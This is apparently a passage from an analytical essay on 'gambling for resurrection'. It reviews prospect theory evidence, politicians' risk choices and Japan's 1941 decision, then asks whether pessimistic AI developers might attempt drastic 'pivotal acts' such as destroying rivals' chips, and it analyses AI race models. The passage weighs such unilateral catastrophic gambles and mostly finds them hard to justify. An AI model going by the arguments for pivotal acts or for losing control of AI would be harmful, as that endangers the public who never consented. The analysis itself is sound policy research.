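| Lose 900 for certain | 1 | 398 | −398 |
| 90% chance of losing 1,000 | 0.775 | 437 | −338 |
| Lose 100 for certain | 1 | 58 | −58 |
| 10% chance of losing 1,000 | 0.170 | 437 | −74 |

The same person gambles in the first choice and plays safe in the second. Prospect theory predicts risk seeking when a large loss is likely and caution when it is unlikely, so the common summary "people take risks when they are losing" is wrong. With the 1992 figures, the switch from caution to risk seeking comes when the chance of the loss is about one in four.

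The gamble is attractive almost entirely because of probability weighting. If people weighted probabilities accurately, the 90 percent gamble would be worth −393, hardly better than the certain loss at −398. But a 10 percent chance of escape reduces the weight of the loss by 23 points rather than 10. Someone who thinks ruin is certain unless he acts may therefore give far too much weight to a small chance of avoiding it. Tversky and Kahneman warn, however, that the formula is unreliable for extreme probabilities, which people may either exaggerate or ignore, so it gives no firm prediction about a one-in-a-thousand chance of rescue.

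These figures come from 25 graduate students, who made repeated choices between gambles and certain sums. The table shows the certain loss that the median student considered as bad as a given chance of losing $200.

| Chance of losing $200 | Average loss | Equally bad certain loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $2 | $3 |
| 10% | $20 | $23 |
| 50% | $100 | $89 |
| 90% | $180 | $155 |
| 99% | $198 | $190 |

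When the chance of loss was 90 percent, the median student preferred gambling to paying $160, even though the gamble cost $20 more on average. This is a stronger form of risk seeking than preferring the riskier of two options with the same average. When the chance of loss was 10 percent, the median student would pay slightly more than the average loss to avoid the gamble. The pattern reversed for gains, with students cautious about likely gains and risk seeking for unlikely ones. Of the 25 students, 22 showed the full pattern across likely and unlikely losses and gains.

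None of this involved ruin. Kahneman and Tversky had noted in 1979 that a person's dislike of losses might rise sharply near the point where he would have to sell his house. Prospect theory can therefore explain why many managers avoided a gamble once it might bankrupt the company, by changing the shape of the value function for such losses, but the 1992 formula doesn't include that change.

### How well the pattern replicates

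In the summer of 2019, researchers put 17 of the 1979 questions to 4,098 people in 19 countries, adjusting the sums to local incomes. Sixteen of these questions had originally produced a clear majority for one option. With all countries pooled, the majority chose the same option in 15 of those 16 questions. Most effects were smaller than in 1979, which is common when researchers repeat an old experiment with a much larger sample.

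The reversal between gains and losses was the least reliable result, appearing in 73 percent of the tests across countries. The failures came from three of the five pairs of questions that tested it. Two of those pairs involved chances of 0.2 percent or less, and the third compared a 20 percent chance with a 25 percent one. The reversal appeared in all 19 countries for the other two pairs, in which at least one option had a chance of 80 percent or more.

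Oliver's experiment in *Reflecting on reflection* found a similar split. It strongly supported the reversal for likely outcomes but gave no general support for it when outcomes were unlikely. The evidence is therefore better for risk seeking when a loss is probable, which is the part of prospect theory that matters most for gambling for resurrection, than for caution when a loss is improbable.

These are averages, and individuals vary a good deal. Philip Millroth and colleagues ran many of the same questions in a single country and looked for nine kinds of choice that prospect theory explains and standard theory does not. Their participants most often made only two. The researchers in 19 countries did a similar count and most often found five. They suspect they found more because fewer of their participants were bad with numbers. Even so, a leader picked at random might easily be someone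 the theory doesn't describe.

The curvature of the value function is also in some doubt. *A parametric analysis of prospect theory's functionals for the general population* (Booij, van Praag and van de Kuilen, 2009) measured it in a representative sample of 1,935 people and found less than older methods had suggested. This matters little for the choices above, which depend mainly on how people weight probabilities.

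### Experiments on politicians

Politicians might behave differently from students because they have more practice at making decisions, or because elections and parties select unusual people. German members of parliament, for example, rated their own willingness to take risks at 6.4 out of 10 on average, compared with 4.8 for the general public. Since politicians may take more risks than other people even when they are not losing, a fair test of prospect theory has to measure whether their choices change when they see themselves as losing.

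*Nonrepresentative Representatives* (Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues, 2017) used a problem devised by Kahneman and Tversky. In the problem, as described in Pacific Standard's *Politicians Really Aren’t Better Decision Makers* (2014), a disease is going to kill 600 people. One programme saves 200 of them for certain. The other has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Half the participants read about lives saved, and half read an otherwise identical version about lives lost, in which "200 will be saved" became "400 will die".

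According to *Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives”*, 154 members of parliament in Belgium, Canada and Israel chose the risky programme 41 percent of the time when the options were described in terms of lives saved, and 80 percent of the time when they were described in terms of lives lost. Among ordinary citizens the figures were 36 and 71 percent, so the wording swayed politicians about as much as it swayed citizens. Making the politicians feel more accountable had no clear effect, although the sample was too small to rule out a moderate one.

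This is good evidence that a reference point can change what politicians choose. It is weaker evidence about gambling for resurrection, because both programmes save 200 people on average and no politician's seat depended on the answer. We can't infer that the same politicians would accept a risky programme that saved only 150 on average.

Sheffer and colleagues also asked 382 members whether they would put another $100 million into a government loan programme that had lost money. About 84 percent said yes, compared with 71 percent of citizens, which the researchers interpret as a stronger tendency to escalate commitment after a loss. But officials in the scenario predicted that the programme would recover the extra money and everything it had lost, so anyone who believed them should have said yes. Members were also no more likely to say yes when the earlier loss was $200 million (81 percent)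 than when it was $50 million (86 percent), although a reluctance to accept losses should have made the larger one harder to write off.

Linde and Vis (2017), in *Do Politicians Take Risks Like the Rest of Us?*, gave Dutch members of parliament choices involving real money and hypothetical political choices. The members departed from standard theory in the direction that prospect theory predicts, but somewhat less than other people did. According to Vis and Stolwijk, in *In 'A League of Their Own?'*, the members' attitudes to risk changed between gains and losses much as students' did, but the members distorted probabilities less. If the 1992 figures are roughly right, this difference matters because those distortions produce most of the appetite for risk when a loss is likely. Another experiment, *How politicians make decisions under risk*, also found politicians less willing than students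 to gamble over losses.

Linde and Vis found that politicians' reference points depended more on votes than on policy. A politician who is about to lose votes may therefore feel that he is losing even if his policies are succeeding. This makes it hard to separate the psychological explanation for his risk-taking from the explanation that he simply wants to stay in office.

Sheffer and Loewen (2019), in *Electoral Confidence, Overconfidence, and Risky Behavior*, found that the members most confident of re-election were the most willing to take risks, largely because they were overconfident. The actual safety of their seats made no difference. This result is hard to reconcile with either the psychological or the self-interest account, since both predict that politicians who expect to lose will be the ones who gamble. It also fits poorly with the finding that German members in closer races were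 more likely to sign a letter against Armin Laschet, though signing a letter is a different kind of risk from the ones in a survey.

### From the laboratory to foreign policy

In the 1990s the political scientist Jack Levy worked out what prospect theory might imply for relations between states. People adjust their reference points quickly after a gain but slowly after a loss. A country that seizes a province may soon regard it as its own, while the country that lost it still treats the old border as the reference point. Both sides think they are defending what belongs to them, so both may take large risks to avoid a loss, and both would see a bargain as a defeat even if it seemed fair to outsiders.

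Rose McDermott applied prospect theory to American presidents. In April 1980 Jimmy Carter sent helicopters to rescue more than fifty Americans whom Iranian militants had taken hostage in Tehran. The mission failed and eight servicemen died. McDermott argued that Carter compared his situation with the time before the hostages were taken, so that continued waiting felt like a loss. Cyrus Vance, his secretary of state, opposed the mission and resigned over it. He thought the hostages were reasonably safe and that talks would eventually free them. Both men had much the same information, so their disagreement is useful evidence. But Carter also faced an election in November and Vance did not, so a survival threshold might explain the difference just as well.

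Jeffrey Taliaferro developed a broader version of the argument in *Balancing Risks* (2004). The book asks why great powers take such risks over distant places that matter little to their security, and why they persist when things go badly. He argues that leaders do so mainly to avoid losing power or prestige, and less often to gain it. One of his cases is Japan's decision to fight the United States.

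### Japan in 1941

Japan had been at war in China for four years when its troops moved into southern Indochina in July 1941. The United States, which supplied most of Japan's oil, froze Japanese assets and soon cut off the oil. On July 31 Osami Nagano, the chief of the naval staff, told Emperor Hirohito that the reserves would last two years, or eighteen months in a war, and that it would be better to strike first, though he was not sure that Japan could win. The emperor told an adviser afterwards that this would be a war of desperation.

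In September Nagano compared Japan to a gravely ill patient who might die in an operation but would slowly decline without one. The prime minister, Fumimaro Konoe, was looking for a compromise with the Americans, who wanted Japanese troops out of China. Hideki Tojo, the army minister, refused to withdraw them, saying this would throw away everything the war had won and endanger Japan's hold on Manchuria and Korea. Konoe resigned in October and Tojo replaced him. On November 5 Tojo told a conference attended by the emperor that he feared Japan would become a third-class nation within two or three years if it sat tight. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on December 7.

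Prospect theory describes these arguments well. Tojo's reference point was an empire that included much of China, so a return to Japan's position in the mid-1930s looked to him like a disaster. Nagano's patient faces the same kind of choice as someone choosing between a sure loss of 900 and a 90 percent chance of losing 1,000. Both men treated decline as certain and defeat as only possible, and the theory predicts that people will take large risks to escape a certain loss.

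But an unbiased government might have reasoned in a similar way. Japan's oil was running down while the United States was building an enormous fleet, so if war was coming anyway, it was better to fight in 1941 than in 1943. On November 1 the finance minister, Okinori Kaya, doubted that the American fleet would attack if Japan did nothing. Nagano replied that Japan couldn't count on that, and that its enemies would be stronger in three years. As Powell's model shows, a declining state that expects to be attacked later needs no psychological bias to fight now.

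That explains the timing better than it explains the refusal to leave China. An agreement with the Americans might have restored the oil supply and removed much of the reason for haste. Japan's leaders may have rejected it because they could not accept the loss, as prospect theory suggests. They may also have feared that one concession would lead to demands for more, which would make the "certain" loss larger than it looked. Or they may have feared the personal consequences. Army officers had murdered several senior politicians in the 1930s, and it was embarrassing for admirals to say that they could not win a war with the United States after the navy had spent years demanding money to prepare for one.

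Japan's leaders also had some hope. In a plan adopted in mid-November, they assumed that Germany would help to defeat Britain and that the Americans would then lose the will to fight. To the extent that they believed this, they were overrating their chances, which is a different mistake from knowingly accepting a bad bet. The decision fits the definition of a gamble for resurrection fairly well, since they expected ruin and said so, but it doesn't show which of the explanations is right.

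### Choosing the reference point afterwards

The most serious objection to these case studies is that a historian who knows what a leader did can usually find a reference point that explains it. Suppose Japan's position before the embargo was worth 100 to its leaders, peace on American terms was worth 30 and total defeat was worth nothing. War offered a 20 percent chance of keeping the 100 and an 80 percent chance of defeat, so it was worth 20 on average and peace was the better choice. The 1992 formulas, now including loss aversion where it matters, give these results:

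| Reference point | Peace | War | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The position before the embargo | Certain loss of 70, worth −95 | 80% chance of losing 100, worth −87 | War |
| Peace on American terms | No gain or loss, worth 0 | 20% chance of gaining 70 and 80% chance of losing 30, worth −19 | Peace |

The facts are identical in the two rows. If Japan had settled, an analyst could have said that its leaders had adjusted to their reduced circumstances, and prospect theory would have seemed to explain that too. Tversky and Kahneman admit that they have no formal theory of how people frame a decision. This hardly matters in an experiment, where the researcher can set the reference point by wording the question, but a historian has to infer it.

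Vieider and Vis (2019), in *Prospect Theory and Political Decision Making*, criticise political applications of the theory for selective modelling and for rationalising events after the fact. Selective applications often use the reference point but ignore probability. The theory predicts that a leader who sees himself as losing but thinks disaster is unlikely will be cautious, so a case study that does not examine how likely he thought disaster was tests only part of the prediction.

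Historians can reduce the problem by fixing the reference point from documents written before the choice. Tojo's arguments about China meet that standard, because he made them before the decision for war. A better test would be to find leaders who had the same information but different reference points, and check whether they disagreed in the way the theory predicts. Comparing Carter and Vance is an attempt at this. But a historian may learn about a leader's reference point mainly from his arguments for the option he preferred, and a leader who already wants a war has good reason to describe peace as an intolerable loss.

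Another objection is that nearly all experiments on losses use small or imaginary stakes, because researchers can't ethically take a year's salary from a volunteer. Tversky and Kahneman reply that paying people according to their choices rarely changes the main results. They also cite experiments in Beijing, where an American research budget could pay students sums that were large relative to their incomes, but those students were choosing among chances to win. Nobody has shown in a laboratory how people choose when they may really lose everything.

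Foreign policy also lacks the option with a certain outcome that most of these experiments offer. Levy pointed out that leaders usually choose between two risky courses, and it is often unclear which is riskier. Peace on American terms might have led to stable trade, to further demands or to a coup in Tokyo. If Japan's leaders saw peace as a gamble of this kind, the table above is too simple, and prospect theory may not favour war even when they measure gains and losses from their old position.

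Finally, groups make most of these decisions. Tojo could not go to war without the navy, and the army and navy had different enemies, budgets and ideas of which losses Japan could not accept. Experiments don't settle how deciding as a group affects risk-taking, since some have found that groups take more risk than their members would individually, and others that groups come closer to the choices standard theory recommends. Researchers who refer to "Japan's reference point" in a case study therefore have to explain whose it was and how it prevailed.

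### Separating psychology from incentives

Some observations could distinguish prospect theory from explanations based on incentives. The table assumes that everything else about the choice stays the same.

| Change | Unwilling to accept a loss | Someone else pays | Only survival counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the same outcomes as gains | Gambles less | No change | No change |
| Make the gambler pay the whole loss | Still gambles | Stops | Still gambles |
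| Offer only gambles too small to prevent ruin | May still gamble | No reason to gamble | No reason to gamble |
| Guarantee the gambler's position if it accepts the loss | Still gambles | Stops if the position is worth enough | Stops |

The clearest way to test prospect theory against an institutional explanation of risk-taking is to change how the same outcomes are described. Politicians given the disease problem respond to such a change. The leaders in Goemans and Fey's model would not, because their appetite for risk comes entirely from political institutions.

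In the third row, a firm that will fail if it loses more than 500 is on course to lose 900. It could instead take an even chance of losing 800 or 1,000. Neither result would save it, so an owner who cared only about survival would have no reason to gamble. Under prospect theory, the gamble is slightly better, at −394 against −398 for losing 900, mainly because an even chance of the larger loss gets a weight of only about 45 percent. The difference is too small to detect in any single firm, but a pattern of distressed firms taking many small risks that could never rescue them would be hard to explain by incentives.

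A guarantee is more practical to study because governments sometimes offer leaders amnesty or exile. A dictator who trusted such an offer but kept fighting would be acting either as prospect theory predicts or out of conviction. His choice would not be evidence for or against the theory if he kept fighting because he distrusted the offer.

Changes of leader are a poor test of whether leaders keep fighting because they fear punishment or because they want to recover losses. Prorok thinks that leaders who were not responsible for a civil war end it sooner because they have less to fear. But a successor who takes over a movement that has already lost most of its territory may also treat what remains as his reference point, while his predecessor was still trying to win back what he had once held. Both accounts predict that the successor will settle. To separate them, we would need successors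 who faced the same punishment as the leaders they replaced.

Banks that hold the same bond at different recorded values can be compared unusually directly, because the bond's prospects are the same for all of them but selling it would be a loss for some and a gain for others. Fuster and colleagues found that banks were reluctant to sell at a loss, as we would expect if the recorded value served as a reference point. Incentives mattered too, since the reluctance was stronger where a sale would reduce regulatory capital, but the other banks were also reluctant. Their managers may have disliked accepting a loss, or they may have worried about what shareholders would think when they reported one.

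## What each explanation predicts about AI developers who expect catastrophe

An AI developer who expects the technology to kill everyone seems to have as little to lose as the gambler who needs $40 by morning. If humanity will probably die anyway, a dangerous project with some chance of preventing this might look worth trying. The argument runs as follows:

1. The developer thinks the default risk of catastrophe is high. (This is the probability of an AI catastrophe, as the developer sees it, if that developer does nothing out of the ordinary.)
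2. The developer thinks a risky deployment of its own AI might prevent the catastrophe.
3. The developer thinks a failed deployment would be no worse than what would happen anyway.
4. The developer has the power to go ahead.

Conclusion: the developer should accept risks that it would otherwise refuse.

The deployment is usually a "pivotal act", one drastic step that stops anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), discusses such acts in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*. His usual example is burning all the GPUs, the chips that developers use to train AI. He does not advocate this, and mentions it only to show roughly how powerful the AI would have to be.

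Yudkowsky writes that he would accept an AI able to carry out a pivotal task if it had less than a 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people. Hardly anyone who thought humanity was safe would agree to that. But he also thinks developers are nowhere near able to build an AI even that safe, so he is describing how far he would lower his standards, not urging anyone to try.

### How much danger pessimism can justify

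Suppose a pivotal act has probability *s* of succeeding and ending the danger for good. With probability *b* it backfires and causes the catastrophe. Otherwise it changes nothing, and the default risk of catastrophe, *d*, remains. If the developer acts, then

risk of catastrophe = *b* + (1 − *s* − *b*) × *d*

This is lower than *d* only if

*b* ÷ *s* < *d* ÷ (1 − *d*)

The table shows how much more likely a backfire can be than a success before the act stops reducing the risk.

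| Default risk of catastrophe | Highest acceptable ratio of backfire to success |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 |
| 25% | 0.33 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 99 |

Suppose an act has a 20 percent chance of preventing catastrophe, a 40 percent chance of causing it, and a 40 percent chance of changing nothing. A developer who puts the default risk of catastrophe at 90 percent expects the act to cut it to 76 percent. Someone who puts the default risk at 5 percent expects the same act to raise it to 42 percent, and so would want to stop the developer even if they agreed on the act's possible effects and their odds.

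The acceptable ratio also rises steeply near certainty. A developer whose estimate rises from 90 to 99 percent can accept a ratio 11 times as high, although it is hard to imagine evidence that would distinguish the two estimates.

### Whether catastrophe is the default

Few experts give estimates that would justify a desperate act. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 experts, whose median estimate of the chance of an extinction-level event was 5 percent. A tenth of them put it at 25 percent or more. Individual estimates vary widely. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has put the chance at 99.99 percent, while Yann LeCun, who founded AMI Labs, considers catastrophe much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Some people who give such estimates mean extinction,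 and others mean a loss of control over society, which at least some people would survive.

If the chance of catastrophe is 25 percent, a pivotal act is worth attempting only if it is more than three times as likely to succeed as to backfire. A developer might well take a bet with odds that good, but it wouldn't be a last resort.

However, these estimates may not measure the default risk of catastrophe. A chief executive who says 20 percent may already be counting on the company's own safety work, and might say 60 percent if asked about the risk without it. We would need that second estimate to apply the argument to a particular developer, but interviewers seldom ask for it.

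The developer must also consider whether waiting would improve the odds. In the example above, acting now gives a 24 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe. Suppose the opportunity to act will disappear if the developer waits, but governments and companies might reach an agreement that raises the chance to 60 percent. Without an agreement, it stays at 10 percent. The developer should wait if an agreement is more than 28 percent likely. If the opportunity will remain, the developer should wait even if an agreement is much less likely, as long as the delay does no harm.

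Yudkowsky thinks abstaining only postpones the catastrophe. Because chips are everywhere and algorithms keep improving, he expects that two years after one actor can destroy the world, five more will be able to. He thinks an agreement among the leading developers would not be enough unless progress in hardware and software stopped completely everywhere. This is a serious objection to weak agreements, but he also writes that a textbook from a hundred years in the future would probably let people build a safe superintelligence in six months. If knowledge is what researchers lack, a delay could help a lot, provided they used it well.

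Unlike a roulette wheel, other developers also react to what a developer does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing increases the risks and makes opponents more likely to race. Critch (2022), in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, makes a similar point about pivotal acts. If a company planned to destroy everyone else's AI chips, its rivals would become more frightened and more desperate to act first. A developer who expects catastrophe may therefore be partly predicting what other frightened developers will do, and preparing to gamble would make that prediction more likely to come true.

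### Whether a risky deployment could prevent it

The reason a developer expects catastrophe matters as much as how likely they think it is. Developers who are pessimistic because they think alignment, which means getting an AI to pursue the goals its developers intend, is extremely hard should expect the same trouble with their own AI. If alignment is so hard that the default risk of catastrophe is 95 percent, a pivotal act might succeed 5 percent of the time and backfire 80 percent of the time. Attempting one would then cut the risk only to about 94 percent. Yudkowsky argues that developers can't avoid this problem by building a weaker AI, because no AI is both weak enough to be safe and strong enough for a pivotal act.

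Other developers expect catastrophe because they think their rivals are careless. For them the argument is much stronger, since their own AI might be safe even if a rival's would not be. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, calls the resulting incentive a "saviour premium", which equals the loss from ruin multiplied by the difference between the developer's own chance of deploying AI safely and its rival's. But every developer can believe it is more careful than its rivals, and most of them would have to be wrong.

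A pessimist can also seek more variance without choosing something dangerous. Ladish, in *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, borrows an idea from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is far behind should stop trying to limit the damage and plan for the few cards that could still win the game. For AI, he suggests this might mean, for example, searching for alignment strategies that might work and policies that would gain time. He warns that this doesn't justify carrying out bad plans, and that most crazy or violent ones are unlikely to work.

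An unconventional research project with a 2 percent chance of solving alignment and almost no chance of causing a catastrophe reduces the risk however pessimistic the developer is. A developer who expects catastrophe has good reason to prefer it to a safe project that could never be enough to prevent one. Expecting catastrophe therefore supports long shots in general, but it supports dangerous ones only if they are much more likely to succeed than the harmless ones.

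Critch suggests spreading the work among many institutions. States and companies might separately secure their networks and install devices that could shut down computers running rogue AI. He thinks this would involve less extreme risks because no single actor would change the whole world at once. Yudkowsky replied that such a system might need worldwide surveillance and force against countries that refused to join, and that Critch's plan sounded less frightening only because it was vague. His objection to the example is reasonable, but several governments that must approve each step have more opportunities to notice a mistake than one company acting alone.

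### Whether failure would be no worse

The bank's owners could ignore losses that took the bank's value below zero because the law made other people bear them. No law limits the harm from a failed pivotal act, and the developer thinks the act has little downside only because it believes the victims would have died anyway.

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) argues that such risks are unacceptable. He imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a drawbridge as it starts to open. The jump would save five minutes but has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse, because the possible harm is so much greater than the benefit. He thinks releasing ever more powerful AI is similarly unbalanced, but with far more at stake and without asking the people put at risk.

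A developer who expects catastrophe could reply that the taxi's brakes have already failed, so the car will go into the canal unless the driver tries the jump. If that were true, the imbalance would disappear. But most of the passengers think the brakes are fine. If they are right, they stand to lose a future they had good reason to expect, even if the driver sincerely believes the brakes have failed.

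Even if the developer is right that catastrophe is coming, a failed attempt to prevent it could be worse than not acting. If the catastrophe would otherwise happen in ten years and the failed attempt kills everyone this year, eight billion people lose ten years of life.

Failure is also worse if the ruin the developer fears is something less than extinction. In 1942 Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the American project to build an atomic bomb, learned that the explosion might set off the oceans. He wrote in his memoir that it would be better to lose the war and accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity (quoted in Polborn, 2025, *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*). He reportedly would accept a risk of no more than about three in a million, and the project continued when calculations gave a slightly lower figure.

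By contrast, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if they thought falling behind a rival was unacceptable. They would be gambling for resurrection if they expected national ruin, but losing control of AI would be far worse than the defeat they feared.

A pivotal act may still raise humanity's expected chance of survival under the developer's own estimates. That doesn't settle whether the developer has the moral right to risk the lives of people who would refuse. Häggström argues that companies should not proceed without democratic consent.

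### Whether the developer can act

Companies close to default did not generally take more risk, perhaps because lenders had taken control. A developer's board, investors or government might intervene in the same way. The developer would also need staff to carry out the plan. Critch points out that these staff would have to be willing to violate property laws and national borders, and that a chief executive would find such people unnerving to employ because they might deploy an AI against the company for their own idea of the greater good.

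The people who are most certain of catastrophe also tend not to run the leading AI companies. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests that the people who do run them managed to convince themselves that building superintelligence would be all right. People who thought in 2015 that alignment might be as difficult as launching a rocket did not found OpenAI. If this is correct, few people have ever met all of the argument's conditions.

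This could change if leaders became pessimistic after building something powerful. A company might see alarming results late in a project, when it already had the means to act and believed its rivals were only months behind. The argument for gambling would be most tempting then, and the company would have little time to check it.

### How developers differ from bankers and wartime leaders

The people who run AI companies have a personal reason for caution that bank owners lack, because they would die in an extinction along with everyone else. A bank's owners can start again after it fails.

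But sharing the danger doesn't make their interests the same as everyone else's. Polborn notes that people accept small risks of death in return for higher wages. Suppose a founder would accept a 1 percent chance of dying for a large enough fortune or a place in history, and takes that chance by deploying an AI that might kill everyone. The expected number of deaths is 80 million, but the founder may have given little thought to any life except their own.

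A losing wartime leader fears being punished personally, so a promise of safe exile might end the war. Such a promise would not sway a developer who fears extinction. The developer and the public want to avoid the same outcome but disagree about the odds. Better evidence or a verifiable agreement might change the developer's mind.

AI companies also have private ruin to fear, such as bankruptcy or losing to a rival. An executive who fears both this and a catastrophe for humanity may find it hard to tell the two fears apart. One test of which matters more would be to offer to guarantee the company's position if everyone slowed down. A company that feared only for itself should accept, while one that thought the slowdown would leave humanity in greater danger might refuse.

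Finally, developers can't learn the odds from past cases. Bankers have thousands of failures to study, and the casino player knows how often red comes up. Yudkowsky writes that developers must get alignment right on the "first critical try", because a sufficiently bad mistake would leave nobody to learn from it. Developers can study weaker systems, but they can't be sure the results will apply to more powerful ones.

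Expert calculations can be badly wrong. Polborn mentions an early hydrogen bomb test that was two and a half times as powerful as its designers had calculated, because they had assumed that one ingredient in the fuel was nearly inert. A developer's estimates of *s* and *b* could easily be further off than that, and the people who prefer to act are likely to be those who have overestimated the chance of success.

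A developer also can't make up for a lost bet with more small ones, as the casino player with good odds can. Häggström discusses the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's "Faust parameter", the highest chance of extinction that someone would accept in return for continued AI development. Aaronson puts his own at 2 percent, partly because he hopes AI will protect humanity from other dangers. Häggström warns companies against applying such a figure to each new model separately. If each release carried an independent 2 percent risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

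### Developers who cannot pay for the harm they cause

If limited liability is the explanation, even developers who think catastrophe is very unlikely will take too much risk, because they have no financial reason to worry about harm they could never pay for. Friedman calls this the "judgment-proof problem". To show how large such harm could be, he cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion.

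Suppose a company worth $500 billion could earn $10 billion from a deployment that has a 1 percent chance of causing $16 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $160 billion, but the owners' expected loss is at most $5 billion, so they gain by going ahead. This would be risk shifting, like the bet that the solvent bank with assets of 104 was willing to make, and the company doesn't have to be in trouble or expect ruin to do it.

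The prediction should depend on the company and the size of the accident. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, takes $20 billion as roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover. He thought Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily pay that much, but was less confident that start-ups at the time could. So richer companies should be more careful than poorer ones to avoid a $20 billion accident, but none of them has enough financial reason to avoid a $16 trillion one.

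Future profits complicate this, as charter value did for banks. Trout describes a model by Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which a company can fail because it earns too little or because it causes an accident. If it is mainly afraid of running out of money, it spends less on safety than the judgment-proof problem alone would suggest. If it is mainly afraid of an accident, it may spend more than is best for society. A start-up short of cash and a profitable company with a valuable reputation could therefore respond to the same danger in opposite ways.

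Government insurance could weaken the second company's caution. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* recommends that the United States prepare a federal backstop for catastrophic AI losses, modelled on its scheme for nuclear accidents. Trout says the nuclear scheme charged essentially flat rates, so a backstop that copied it would reward caution no more than flat-rate deposit insurance did.

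Limited liability best explains carelessness about disasters that owners expect to survive, because it protects their money and not their lives. It does not explain why anyone would risk extinction. The prospect of damages would not deter owners from that risk, since no one would be left to collect, but escaping payment would not be a reason to take it either.

### Pessimists who gamble, pay or freeze

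If only survival counts, a developer's choice should depend on its estimate of the default risk of catastrophe. An act that is nine times as likely to backfire as to succeed makes sense only if that risk is above 90 percent. If the risk is 10 percent, even an act that succeeds eight times as often as it backfires would increase the danger. This explanation predicts desperate acts only from developers who think failure is nearly certain. It also predicts that they will give up the gamble if offered a safer way to reduce the risk by as much.

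Prospect theory makes the same prediction when a developer is only choosing between different chances of the same catastrophe, since it also favours the lower chance. Its prediction differs when the safe option brings a certain loss, such as a long pause that would remove the danger but also the developer's lead and profits. With Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 figures, someone who puts the risk at 10 percent would give up about 13 percent of everything at stake to remove it, which is more than the average loss of 10 percent. Someone who puts the risk at 90 percent would give up only about 75 percent, and would gamble rather than give up more.

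So prospect theory predicts that a developer who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent will make sacrifices to guard against it, while one who puts it at 90 percent will gamble. This reverses the common idea that people ignore small risks and act on large ones. The prediction is rough because nobody knows whether people think about extinction as they do about small sums of money. A developer who has lived with a bleak forecast for years may also have stopped seeing it as a loss.

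The findings on companies near ruin suggest that some pessimists will not gamble. Oil companies that were close to default moved their money to safer wells, and many managers avoided a gamble that might bankrupt the company. A frightened developer might similarly cancel a project, or its staff might leave. MIRI, whose researchers are among the most pessimistic in the field, said in its 2024 strategy update that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. But MIRI was not building frontier AI, so it had less to give up than a company would.

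Threat rigidity could instead make developers keep to their existing plans. A company might release its next model on schedule because nobody can face reconsidering the decision. An outsider could easily mistake this for a gamble, although the company would not have chosen to take more risk than before.

Competition might make developers reckless even without these mechanisms. In Polborn's model, it does so even when everyone fears a catastrophe much more than they value winning. Participants in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) often chose unsafe development even when the risk was highest. The table therefore includes competition as a rival explanation.

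| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Other people bear the loss | Developers take too much risk of harm they could not pay for, whatever they believe about the default risk of catastrophe | Developers who could not pay for an accident take as much care to avoid it as similar ones who could |
| Only survival counts | Developers choose an act that will probably backfire only if they think catastrophe is nearly certain, and drop it for a safer alternative that works as well | Developers with low estimates choose such acts, or pessimists turn down an alternative they believe would work better |
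| Unwillingness to accept a loss | Developers overpay for precautions at an estimate of 10% and reject worthwhile ones at 90% | Developers reject worthwhile precautions at 10% and accept them at 90% |
| Caution or rigidity near ruin | Some developers stop, leave or keep to their old plans as they become more pessimistic | Growing pessimism regularly leads developers to start new and riskier projects |
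| Competition | Developers take more risk when rivals are close, whatever they believe about the default risk of catastrophe | Developers take the same risks after their rivals have verifiably stopped |

The most useful evidence would come from a developer whose estimate of the chance of catastrophe changed while its finances and rivals stayed the same. If it then took a risk it had previously refused, and its internal documents gave the new estimate as the reason, that would be strong evidence of gambling for resurrection. Public statements are much weaker evidence. *Making Sense of the Death Race* suggests that some executives who talk about the end of the world may never have really imagined it happening. If so, their stated belief is unlikely to drive them to take desperate risks.

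## How AI developers behave in practice

If AI developers behaved like the owners of insolvent thrifts, those furthest behind their rivals would take the most risk. Researchers have built several formal models of AI races to find out whether this should happen. The models give different answers, mainly because they differ in what they assume developers know and how much they assume developers mind losing.

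### Who cuts safety in a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team whose capability minus safety is highest builds the AI. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI works, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At an enmity of 1, a team thinks losing the race is as bad as a disaster, so it has nothing to lose by taking a risk to win.

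Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1, and each team's capability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2. If each team knows only its own capability, a team with capability *x* chooses a safety level of *x*/2, so weaker teams take fewer precautions. If both capabilities are public, only the gap between them matters. When the leader has a capability of 1.5 and its rival 1.1, the leader can set its safety level no higher than 0.4 without risking its lead. That lowers its score to 1.1, which the rival could match by dropping all precautions. The rival is more reckless, but the leader wins, so the danger comes from the precautions the leader skipped to stay ahead.

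| What the teams know | Who cuts safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | Neither team | 0% |
| Only their own capability | Both, and the weaker team more | 33% |
| Both capabilities | Both, if the gap is less than 1 | 42% |

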